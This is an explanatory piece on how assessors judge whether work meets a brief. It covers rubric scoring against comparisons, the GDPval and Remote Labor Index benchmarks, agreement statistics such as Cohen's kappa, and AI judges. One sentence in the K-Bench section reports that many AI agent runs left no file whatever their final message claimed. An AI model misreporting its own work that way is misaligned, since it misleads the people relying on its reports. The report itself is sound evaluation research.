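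Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation after pooling all the lawyers' judgements on a task. They averaged the rubric scores at each level and used the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons. This model gives each level a strength. If two levels have strengths x and y, it estimates the chance that a lawyer prefers the first as eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

### Why the second gap is smaller

Comparisons lead rubrics by 0.758 on the rank correlation but by only 0.127 on single judgements. Part of the difference comes from the scales. Both measures have a maximum of 1, but guessing scores 0 on the rank correlation and 0.5 on the rate for single judgements, so the same improvement over guessing looks about twice as large on the correlation.

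Pooling the comparisons accounts for most of the rest. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison were right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. If each were right 54.2% of the time, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. Pooling would therefore widen a 13-point lead to 29 points without making any individual judgement more accurate. This is only a rough model, because the researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of taking a vote, and lawyers who read similar works may make similar mistakes.

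The smaller gap is more relevant to a client who asks one lawyer to choose between two memos. A single comparison favoured the intended work about two times in three. The very high correlation comes from combining a panel's answers.

The time saved by comparing works also depends on how many there are. Three works require three rubric scores or three comparisons, so comparing was faster. Ten works require ten scores but have 45 possible pairs. At the study's median times, scoring ten works would take about 47 minutes and comparing every pair about 86. With that many works, people would probably compare only some of the pairs.

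### What the lawyers may have noticed

In this experiment, the researchers treated the quality levels they had asked the model to produce as the correct ranking. A lawyer who preferred a "good" memo to an "excellent" one was counted as wrong, even though that particular memo may have been better. Before the lawyers began, an AI judge had picked the excellent work over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. Other ways of creating the levels raised agreement with the intended ranking to as much as 90%, but the researchers chose a less obvious difference so that the comparisons would not be too easy.

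Length is a more serious complication. The excellent works were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always picking the longer work would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers matched it only 66.9% of the time, so they clearly did not always pick the longer work, but length could still have influenced them.

To find out, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They left the excellent work unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent work by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent work in 70.3% of these pairs, but after the change they preferred it in only 43.7%.

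A simple calculation estimates how much of the original preference went with length. Let L be the advantage from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points. If reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q alone, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' 20.3-point preference for excellent work was therefore associated with length. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

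This result weakens the case that comparisons reveal expert qualities that can't be written into a rubric, because some of what they revealed may have been visible without close reading. It doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one misses, and the rewritten works may have improved as they got longer. In the original comparisons, a bigger difference in length also did not make lawyers noticeably more likely to prefer the higher level.

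The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences the researchers created. Two works from different levels received the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. For example, an intermediate memo and an excellent one can both earn the point for identifying the clause on change of control, even if the excellent memo explains the clause much better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that another rubric might have recovered the order more accurately.

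### Why the right order doesn't show conformance

Suppose all three memos misstate the deadline for filing a claim. Lawyers could still rank them in the intended order, but the client should reject them all. If all three state the deadline correctly and meet every other requirement, the ranking could be the same, but the client should accept them all. Raising or lowering every work's quality by ten points can change which ones pass but not which one is best.

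The labels don't set a threshold for acceptance either. "Intermediate" describes the instructions the model received, and the study did not establish that a client would reject intermediate work or accept excellent work.

For the same reason, the many ties are not necessarily a fault in the rubrics. If a client needs a memo to give the correct deadline, and all three memos do, they should tie. The experiment shows that these rubrics were bad at ranking the works, not that they were bad at finding unmet requirements.

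Unlike a bare preference, a rubric also records why a work lost points. Yang and colleagues suggest exploring a combination of the two methods, in which assessors compare works using the rubric as a guide to what to look for.

### GDPval and the professional's version

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons to measure how close AI models come to professional work. OpenAI created 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work that professionals had produced. The professionals averaged 14 years' experience, and the tasks took seven hours on average. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public, and human experts graded the models on these.

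An expert in the relevant occupation received the request, any files that came with it and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a person, since some models had recognisable habits and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a client who asked a second expert would get a different verdict in roughly three cases out of ten. OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time.

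In the original study, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The newest results from human experts are in a conference poster, also called *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026). The top model there, unnamed in the poster's text, won or tied roughly 74% of the time.

Neither percentage is an acceptance rate. The acceptance rate could be higher, because some losing deliverables may have been good enough to use, or lower, because some winners may have beaten a weak reference or missed an essential requirement. Most of the references probably meet their specifications, since experienced professionals made them, but software maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had already merged.

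Experts can prefer one model's work even when another model follows instructions better. In the original study, they liked Claude Opus 4.1's work most, and their reasons show that it was strongest on appearance, such as page formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors.

The experts did consider instructions, and failing to follow them was the most common reason Claude lost. Formatting errors can also violate a brief, especially when more than half the PDFs contain stray black squares, as GPT-5's did. The experts weighed all these faults together, as people do when they choose between two works.

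### The Remote Labor Index asks about acceptance

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and a professional's deliverable. Most of the projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold samples of their past work to the researchers. Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable separately, and the majority decides.

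Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the wording of the question. Evaluators decide whether the AI's work would "satisfy the brief at least as well as the reference", and do so "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". They record the answer on a three-point scale:

| Score | Meaning | Counts as a success? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is much worse in quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it | No |
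| 2 | It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it | Yes |
| 3 | It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's | Yes |

The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that score 2 or 3.

This question combines a comparison with an acceptance decision, and the scale has no score for work that is worse than the professional's but still acceptable. The imaginary film rated 70, with a reference at 80 and a threshold of 60, is an example. An evaluator who gives it a 1 rejects work that a client would have accepted, while one who gives it a 2 wrongly records it as equal to the reference. Evaluators who agreed on quality but scored such cases differently would produce different automation rates.

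Other features of the procedure could raise or lower the rate. Evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's, which may make them look harder for faults in the AI's. They spent 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of 20, so they may have missed faults in complicated files. Mazeika and colleagues also audit every AI deliverable that evaluators mark as a success. This catches false acceptances, but catching false rejections would require a similar audit of the failures.

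### From 2.5% to 41%

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The record was about 16% in July 2026 and 41.3% by November. All these figures come from human evaluators, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge rated work too highly.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
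| Before the July 2026 update | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, which are all consistent with whole numbers of projects out of 240. The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report on the leaderboard. Opus 5.5 (21.3%), GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Google's Gemini Argon (17.1%) ranked below Fable 5.2. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is one project.

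Fable 5 has two published scores for July. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now give 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the higher figure covers only the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. That figure corresponds to 35 successes, so if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 35 out of 240, or 14.6%.

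The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240 and is compatible with the earlier one. The simplest explanation for the difference is that evaluators eventually scored the missing projects and passed three of them, but nobody has published that breakdown, and a few earlier verdicts could also have changed.

Neither figure is precise. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval would be about 12% to 21% for 38 successes, and about 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2's 99 successes. The intervals don't overlap, so the rise between July and November is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of projects.

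Better models may explain only part of the rise since 2025, because the agents' working conditions also improved. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project. For the July update, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added an AI critic that sent work back for revision. These changes bring the later tests closer to how a firm might use the models, but they make it harder to tell how much each improvement contributed.

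### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

In autumn 2025, the best GDPval score was 47.6% and the best Remote Labor Index score was 2.5%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that one of the scores is wrong, or that AI work often beats a professional's but is rarely good enough for a client.

That second conclusion doesn't follow from the wording of the questions. GDPval counts the AI's work as a success when experts rate it as good as or better than the professional's, and the Remote Labor Index also requires the AI's work to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's. If the professional's work is acceptable and quality is a single number, any work that ties with the professional's is acceptable too. The two questions would then usually have the same answer for the same pair of works.

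They could still differ when a deliverable is attractive but misses an essential requirement, because experts may forgive the omission in a comparison. This probably explains some of the difference, but it would have to happen extremely often to explain all of it, and the benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for a person to do the task | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
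| Work | Mostly office work such as writing, research and administration, with some design and media files | 3D models, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications |
| Does the grader know which work is the professional's? | No, though style may give it away | Yes |
| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Basis of the published score | Separate comparisons, up to nine per task for each model | One majority verdict per project |

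The kind of work is probably the most important of these. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the contrast between the benchmarks to the content and context of their tasks. In the first Remote Labor Index results, the few successes included sound editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts. Reports and charts resemble much of the work in GDPval, and they succeeded in the Remote Labor Index even though its evaluators were asking the stricter-sounding question. Failures included corrupted files, videos that stopped after a few seconds and buildings that changed shape between pictures. Those faults are enough to explain why a client would refuse the work, without a stricter question.

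Project length seems to matter less than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on its projects were no lower for work that would take a professional longer. The models had difficulty with some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some illustrations and programs that would take a person hours.

Both benchmarks also leave out much of what professionals do. GDPval gives the model the full context in the request, whereas workers often have to find out what the client needs. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do all of a profession's digital work.

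Evaluators would have to answer both questions about the same deliverables to measure the effect of the question alone. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close, because its evaluators also compare AI systems on the same projects. They decide which deliverable is closer to being acceptable and which is better overall. The researchers convert these answers into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

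At the benchmark's launch, Manus had an Elo rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. That difference implies that evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, although both systems failed more than 97% of the projects. The two methods also ranked some systems in a different order. ChatGPT agent had a higher Elo rating than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (454 against 441) but completed about three projects, while Sonnet completed about five. Differences that small could be due to chance, but the same pattern would also appear if ChatGPT agent came close to completing a project more often than Sonnet but finished fewer.

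## What agreement between assessors shows

Three people judge each AI deliverable in the Remote Labor Index, and Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time about whether the AI's work succeeds. How strongly this agreement supports the verdicts depends on how often the evaluators would have agreed by chance and on whether they could all be making the same mistake.

### Correcting for chance

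Raw agreement is the share of works on which two assessors give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers watch the same 100 films, accept 90 each, and give the same verdict on 84. Their raw agreement is 84%.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

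If each had picked 90 films at random, both would have accepted about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the films and both would have rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would therefore have agreed on 82% without watching anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

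Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. It is so low here because the reviewers accept nearly everything and would usually agree by chance alone. As the table shows, each rejected ten films, but only two of those were the same.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the works. For the two reviewers it is 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it allows any number of assessors, missing verdicts and different kinds of scale. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a study of AI judges, treated all disagreements as equal for yes-or-no verdicts. For ratings from 1 to 5, it used an ordinal version of alpha,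 in which a split between 1 and 5 counts for more than a split between 4 and 5.

Two recent results show how much the chance rate matters. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models sorted medical criteria into types. They agreed 80% of the time but would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa (in Fleiss' version, for more than two assessors) was about 0.43. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI answers to Chinese legal questions using 12,337 yes-or-no criteria written by legal experts. On single criteria, AI verdicts agreed with lawyers' 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59, which implies a chance rate of about 50%. The raw agreement rates are almost identical, but agreement beyond chance is clearly higher in the second result.

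Kappa can be low even when the assessors are accurate. Suppose two assessors are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of works, regardless of how many conform. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the works conform, but only 0.29 if 2.5% do. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore also report the four counts it is calculated from.

### What the 94.4% could mean

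In the first Remote Labor Index results, automation rates ran from 0.8% to 2.5%. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of the works at random, they would agree 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of the time, slightly above the reported agreement rate of 94.4%.

It would be wrong to conclude that the evaluators did worse than chance. Two people who each pass 2.5% of works can disagree on at most 5% of them, so their agreement can't fall below 95%. If 94.4% is the agreement between pairs of evaluators on pass or fail, the individual evaluators must have passed at least 2.8% on average. That is plausible, because a majority vote and a later audit both remove some passes before the published rate. Kappa depends heavily on how much higher the individual rate was:

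| Share of works that each evaluator passed | Agreement by chance | Kappa if pairs agreed on 94.4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

Mazeika and colleagues give no formula for the 94.4%, so it may not be agreement between pairs. If it is the share of projects on which all three evaluators agreed, the average pair agreed 96.3% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.23 at a pass rate of 2.5%. The evaluators also used a three-point scale, so the figure could count a 2 and a 3 as a disagreement even though both are passes. It is also unclear which works the figure covers. The researchers revised the evaluators' instructions until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%, and the final instructions achieved 94.4%. Without the individual verdicts or the formula, readers can't tell whether the evaluators agreed fairly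 well on which works succeeded or hardly at all.

Two of the paper's authors re-evaluated one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections, which puts the rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. This is reassuring, but that upper limit is still more than twice the best agent's automation rate. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables and could answer "first", "second" or "equal", they agreed 56.9% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33.0% if they used the three answers about equally often, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. The probability that one evaluator preferred the first deliverable and another the second was only 5.9%.

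High raw agreement would be more impressive today. For a system that passes 41% of projects, assessors would agree about 52% of the time by chance, so 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.88. But agreement can't be assumed to be as high now as it was in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as AI work became more complex, because early failures were often obvious.

### Error, ambiguity and real difference

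Suppose one assessor passes the Skyline film on whether its pictures fit the words, and another fails it. The first may have made an error because she looked away when the pictures fell behind the voice. If so, she would change her verdict after watching the scene again.

Or they may have seen the same lag but read the criterion differently. The criterion allows "no lag a viewer would notice", and one assessor may take the viewer to be a homeowner while the other assumes a film editor. The client can settle which viewer is meant, as with the meaning of "about 60 seconds".

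They may also agree on the lag and the viewer but still differ over whether half a second is acceptable in a cheap local advertisement. A replay or a message to the client may not change that, because each has a considered view about what is good enough.

Asking for clarification may not resolve an unclear instruction. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguous instructions, which don't give enough context to show what the speaker meant, from vague ones, which rest on a poorly defined concept. Skyline's owner can tell an assessor which viewers he had in mind, but he may have no definition of "trust" to give.

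A client could find out why assessors disagree by having each one judge some of the films again a few weeks later, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Assessors who contradict themselves are making errors or have no settled view. If they are consistent, the client can clarify the criterion and ask again. Any disagreement that remains is the most likely to reflect a real difference in standards. Most studies collect only one verdict from each person, which is not enough to separate these causes.

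### Physicians judging AI answers

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of disagreement between physicians in HealthBench, which tests AI answers to health questions. In their data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, such as referring emergencies or seeking missing context. The verdicts cover 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Two physicians judged most cases. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of their verdicts were "yes", this corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

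A statistical model divided the variance in the verdicts as follows.

| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Everything else | 81.8% | The particular case, and how a particular physician saw it |

Strict and lenient physicians account for very little of the disagreement. The researchers identified seven physicians who graded unusually, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A client who dismisses the harshest assessor will therefore probably not reduce disagreement by much.

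The 81.8% of variance includes both disagreement between physicians over the same case and differences between cases, because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The model has no separate term for the case, so it combines the two. Borgohain and Mariathas come close to attributing the whole share to disagreement when they describe it as noise in the physicians' judgement. A rough calculation can separate the two sources. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree, or about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement over the same case accounts for roughly 60% of it. The rest of the 81.8%, a little over 20 points, probably reflects differences between answers that the physicians recognised.

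Which criterion physicians were judging also explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether they disagreed. They disagreed slightly more on criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained about 1% of the disagreement. Careful wording may still be useful, since physicians had already agreed on these criteria and most of the really bad ones had presumably been removed.

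Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions without uncertainty. If physicians would otherwise disagree in 20% of cases, this would mean disagreement in about 39%. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were 1.01 times as high, which is practically the same as for questions without uncertainty.

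This is surprising, since one would expect experts to differ most where the science is unsettled. One possible explanation is that physicians can easily agree that an answer should express uncertainty when they all know the evidence is uncertain. But if they don't know the patient's age, each may imagine a different patient. The finding suggests that a fuller brief would reduce disagreement, but it doesn't prove this, because nobody added the missing context and asked the physicians again. The labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

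Physicians also disagreed most about answers of middling quality, and mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad. Part of this follows arithmetically from measuring quality by the share of physicians who said "yes", but a smaller effect remained when the researchers left out the verdicts on the case in question. Borgohain and Mariathas cite older research that found a similar pattern among pathologists, whose readings of breast biopsies were 75.3% concordant overall but only 48% concordant for borderline abnormal cells. An assessor team that agrees on obvious passes and failures may agree much less on the work that clients dispute.

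### When more than one verdict is reasonable

An assessor who must answer "yes" or "no" may think either answer is reasonable. Suppose the Skyline film has a soft gradient across the sky, and 100 animators say whether the film is still flat design. The table shows two imaginary groups of animators.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find only "yes" reasonable | 50 | 40 |
| Find only "no" reasonable | 50 | 20 |
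| Find both answers reasonable | 0 | 40 |
| Say "yes" when they must choose | 50 | 50 |
| Include "yes" among the reasonable answers | 50 | 80 |

In group B, 10 of the 40 undecided animators choose "yes" when pressed, which brings the number of "yes" answers to 50. Both groups split evenly when they must choose, but group A has two opposed camps, while most of group B would accept the film.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call the answers that an assessor finds reasonable a *response set*. They write the distribution of forced answers as

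O = F(Eθ).

Here θ gives the share of assessors who would, on careful reflection, hold each response set. E describes how errors change those sets, and F describes how people with more than one reasonable answer choose between them. Even if nobody makes errors, you can't work out θ from O unless the form has an option for every possible response set. For the animators, adding the option "either answer is reasonable" would be enough, provided they always chose it when it applied.

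This matters when someone tests an AI judge against people. Suppose the judge and the animators have identical response sets, but when a set contains both "yes" and "no", the judge outputs "yes" and the animators tend to choose "no". Their forced answers will differ on most borderline films, so the judge will look unreliable. A judge whose response sets match the animators' less closely could look better because it happens to break ties the way they do.

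*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the later version of the paper, tested nine commercial AI models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced answers performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. That is the largest difference, so a client can't use it to estimate the loss on a typical task.

In simulations for the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues found that raters' random errors affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did. Raising the number of human ratings per item from one to three helped more than correcting for either problem. When raters had a complete set of options, one rating per item was enough to select judges as good as those selected using three ratings and an incomplete set.

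Response sets are hard to reconstruct afterwards. For one test, the group used existing ratings of online comments in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" could not be told apart, so they had to assume how often a person who gave either answer would also have found "toxic" reasonable. As the assumed share rose from zero to 40%, the best of five AI judges changed from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Mistral Small.

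The client still has to accept or reject the film. If 80 of 100 animators find acceptance reasonable and 60 find rejection reasonable, someone has to decide how many are enough. That choice also depends on the agreed standard. The owner has a much weaker case for rejecting group B's film if the contract allows rejection only of work that *no* reasonable client would accept than if it requires the work to satisfy *every* reasonable client.

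### Why agreement does not establish validity

If there is a right answer, two assessors who give opposite verdicts can't both be right, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. GDPval's experts, who agreed 71% of the time, would have been wrong in at least 14.5% of their comparisons on average. High agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because assessors who always agree could always be wrong.

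Han and Kim tested whether making AI judges agree more also brings their ratings closer to people's. They used five judges from three companies and rubrics from three existing datasets. An AI editor split each rubric into smaller clauses. The researchers identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and the editor rewrote them using examples of the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

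| Dataset | Change in alpha between the judges (95% interval) | Change in agreement with people (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval, news summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench, medical answers | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR, conversations | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The changes in the last column use a different measure for each dataset, so their sizes are not comparable. On the news summaries, the judges agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Alpha was also 0.074 higher than in the control, so the gain came from rewriting the disputed clauses and not from rewriting in general. The rise on USR was smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for an effect. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench was not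 significant after they corrected for nine comparisons.

A likely explanation for the news summary result is that the rewritten clauses made one reading explicit and the judges all followed it, whether or not the experts had read the rubric that way. The same could happen if an editor replaced "builds trust" with "the crew wear safety gear". Assessors would agree almost perfectly on whether the crew wore safety gear, but the client would learn less from their assessments about trust than before.

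The result does not rule out an improvement of up to about 0.02 on SummEval, and the gain in alpha appeared on only one dataset. The experts' average rating is also an imperfect measure of a summary's quality. If the experts shared a blind spot, judges could improve without their ratings moving closer to that average.

Agreement about averages is even weaker evidence for a verdict on a single work. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five AI models interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers, then compared an AI judge's scores with human ratings of 60 interpretations. The judge broadly agreed with people about which models did better, but its scores differed in size from theirs, and it diverged from them on individual remarks whose meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores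 to eliminate weak models. People rated only 12 interpretations from each model, so even the ranking of the models is rough.

### Outcomes, planted faults and explicit arguments

An assessor's verdicts can also be compared with what happens after delivery. For the Skyline film, a trial screening would give the most direct evidence about trust, but it can be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of homeowners who trust the firm, the client would need about 1,560 who had seen the film and as many who hadn't.

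Ordinary business results cost less but are harder to interpret. Calls to Skyline may rise because of a storm, and a good film may fail because the firm chose a bad time to broadcast it. Clients also rarely use work they have rejected, so they may discover some false acceptances but almost never a false rejection. An outcome can also measure something other than what the brief required, as when a client loses a lawsuit even though the memo met every requirement.

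Another way to test assessors is to give them work that was deliberately made good or bad. An animator could take an acceptable film, remove the client's recording, and check whether the assessors fail it. Before their main study, Han and Kim wrote five clearly good and five clearly bad items for each dataset and required every judge to rank them correctly, allowing one tie. Such a test can identify very poor judges, but passing it is little evidence that a judge can assess borderline work, where HealthBench's physicians had the most trouble. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones.

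The builder's labels can be wrong too. JudgmentBench, which compared scoring with ranking, relied on the quality levels that researchers had asked an AI model to produce. Chen and colleagues used three models of different sizes from one family and assumed that larger models generally give better legal answers. They flagged questions on which the scores reversed the expected order or hardly differed. They then repaired the rubrics with an AI-assisted process, had legal experts confirm each change, and dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. They kept 649 of the 872 questions they had annotated.

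This is a sensible way to find defective rubrics. But the researchers removed the questions that contradicted the expected order, so the remaining questions' agreement with it is not independent evidence that the rubrics are valid. The filter also suits a benchmark better than a conformance check, which has to cover requirements that every version meets.

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, proposed that people who rely on a test should spell out every step from the observed performance to the conclusion and look for evidence for and against each one. For the Skyline film, the steps might be as follows.

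| Step | What it assumes | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the film to a verdict | The assessor applied the criteria correctly | A replay shows that she missed a lag |
| From this verdict to other assessors' | Another qualified assessor would probably say the same | A low kappa on similar films |
| From the verdict to the requirement | Films that pass do build trust | Screenings in which passing films have no effect |
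| From the requirement to the decision | A film that meets the brief is fit for the client's plan | The firm's customers never see advertisements |

Agreement between assessors is mainly evidence about the second step in the argument. A client who sees this can stop paying for a fourth and fifth assessor and spend the money on one screening. But the method produces no evidence of its own, and a supplier can write a persuasive argument that leaves out the weakest step. The argument also has no fixed point at which it is complete, so someone has to decide how much checking the commission is worth.

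### If experts keep disagreeing, is there a fact of conformance?

Suppose ten experienced animators have watched the film twice, asked the client what he meant and corrected their mistakes. Five still say it meets the specification and five say it doesn't.

On one view, the assessors then have no fact to find. If they disagree about whether a design with a borderline gradient still counts as flat, the way designers use the term may not settle the question, and nothing else could make five of them right. Guerdan and colleagues take a related position when they allow an item to have several "correct" ratings because people disagree on principle or the criterion is unclear.

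The opposing view is that disagreement is evidence about the animators, not about the film. For example, a trade rule may settle whether a climber needs a chin strap, although few animators have read it. Experts could also all agree and be wrong, so it would be odd if a fact existed only while they agreed.

Both views allow for persistent disagreement, so the split among the animators doesn't show which is right. The better view depends on what the requirement is about. The second is more convincing when the requirement concerns an effect on viewers or the application of a written rule, because something other than the assessors' opinions makes the verdict true or false. The first is often better for borderline cases of a style, or for how much lag is tolerable in a cheap advertisement. Many disputes are also less persistent than they look. The HealthBench results suggest that missing context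 causes some of them. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged, but nobody asked them to review the same patches again, so we don't know whether that disagreement would have lasted.

A number such as 70% also means different things under the two views. If an assessor says there is a 70% chance that homeowners will trust Skyline more, a screening could provide evidence for or against her forecast, and over many films she could learn whether she is too confident. If seven animators in ten call the gradient flat design, the 70% is a measure of opinion in the trade. Nothing learned later about the film will show that the other three were wrong, and the client and the animator will have to agree on how to handle a borderline case.

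## AI systems as assessors

Paying three people to judge every draft of a short advertisement could soon cost more than the advertisement, so clients and suppliers have a reason to use AI judges. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) spent about $1,000 on 4,806 AI assessments of scientific work, or roughly 21 cents each. The saving is worth little unless somebody knows how often the judge is wrong about that kind of work. Even a judge that did well last year may do badly on newer work.

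### From deliverable to verdict

The simplest AI judge is a language model that reads a request, a response and a rubric, then writes a score. It usually generates text with some randomness, so it can give the same response a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next.

The order of the output also matters, because reasons written after the score can't affect it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a judge of code quality, using 54 repositories that experts had labelled. Tighter definitions, score caps for known defects and extra checking steps did not get the judge past a ceiling. In the last round, the rubric stayed the same but the judge had to write its reasons before its score, which raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3 percentage points to 51.85%. That gain amounts to only five repositories, and the judge still disagreed with the experts on 26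 of the 54.

Other judges can open files and run programs. K-Bench uses real requests that scientists sent to K-Dense, the company behind the study. Each judge received the request, the final answer with the model's name removed, a summary of everything the model did, and read-only access to its files. Judges opened four files on average, then scored the work from 0 to 10 on up to eight dimensions. Access to the files matters because 47.9% of the runs left no file, whatever the final message claimed.

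Somebody also has to decide which scores count as a pass. K-Bench does this by defining an 8 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Another method is to run the judge on work that people have already assessed and choose a cut-off that makes its verdicts agree with theirs.

### A judge tuned on older models

The Center for AI Safety used a frontier AI agent as a judge for the Remote Labor Index and published the results in July 2026. The agent opened both the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center used human verdicts to set the judge's cut-off.

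The Center first ran the judge on work by four earlier systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of that work, and the Center adjusted one threshold for all projects until the judge passed about the same share. It then used the judge on work by two newer models.

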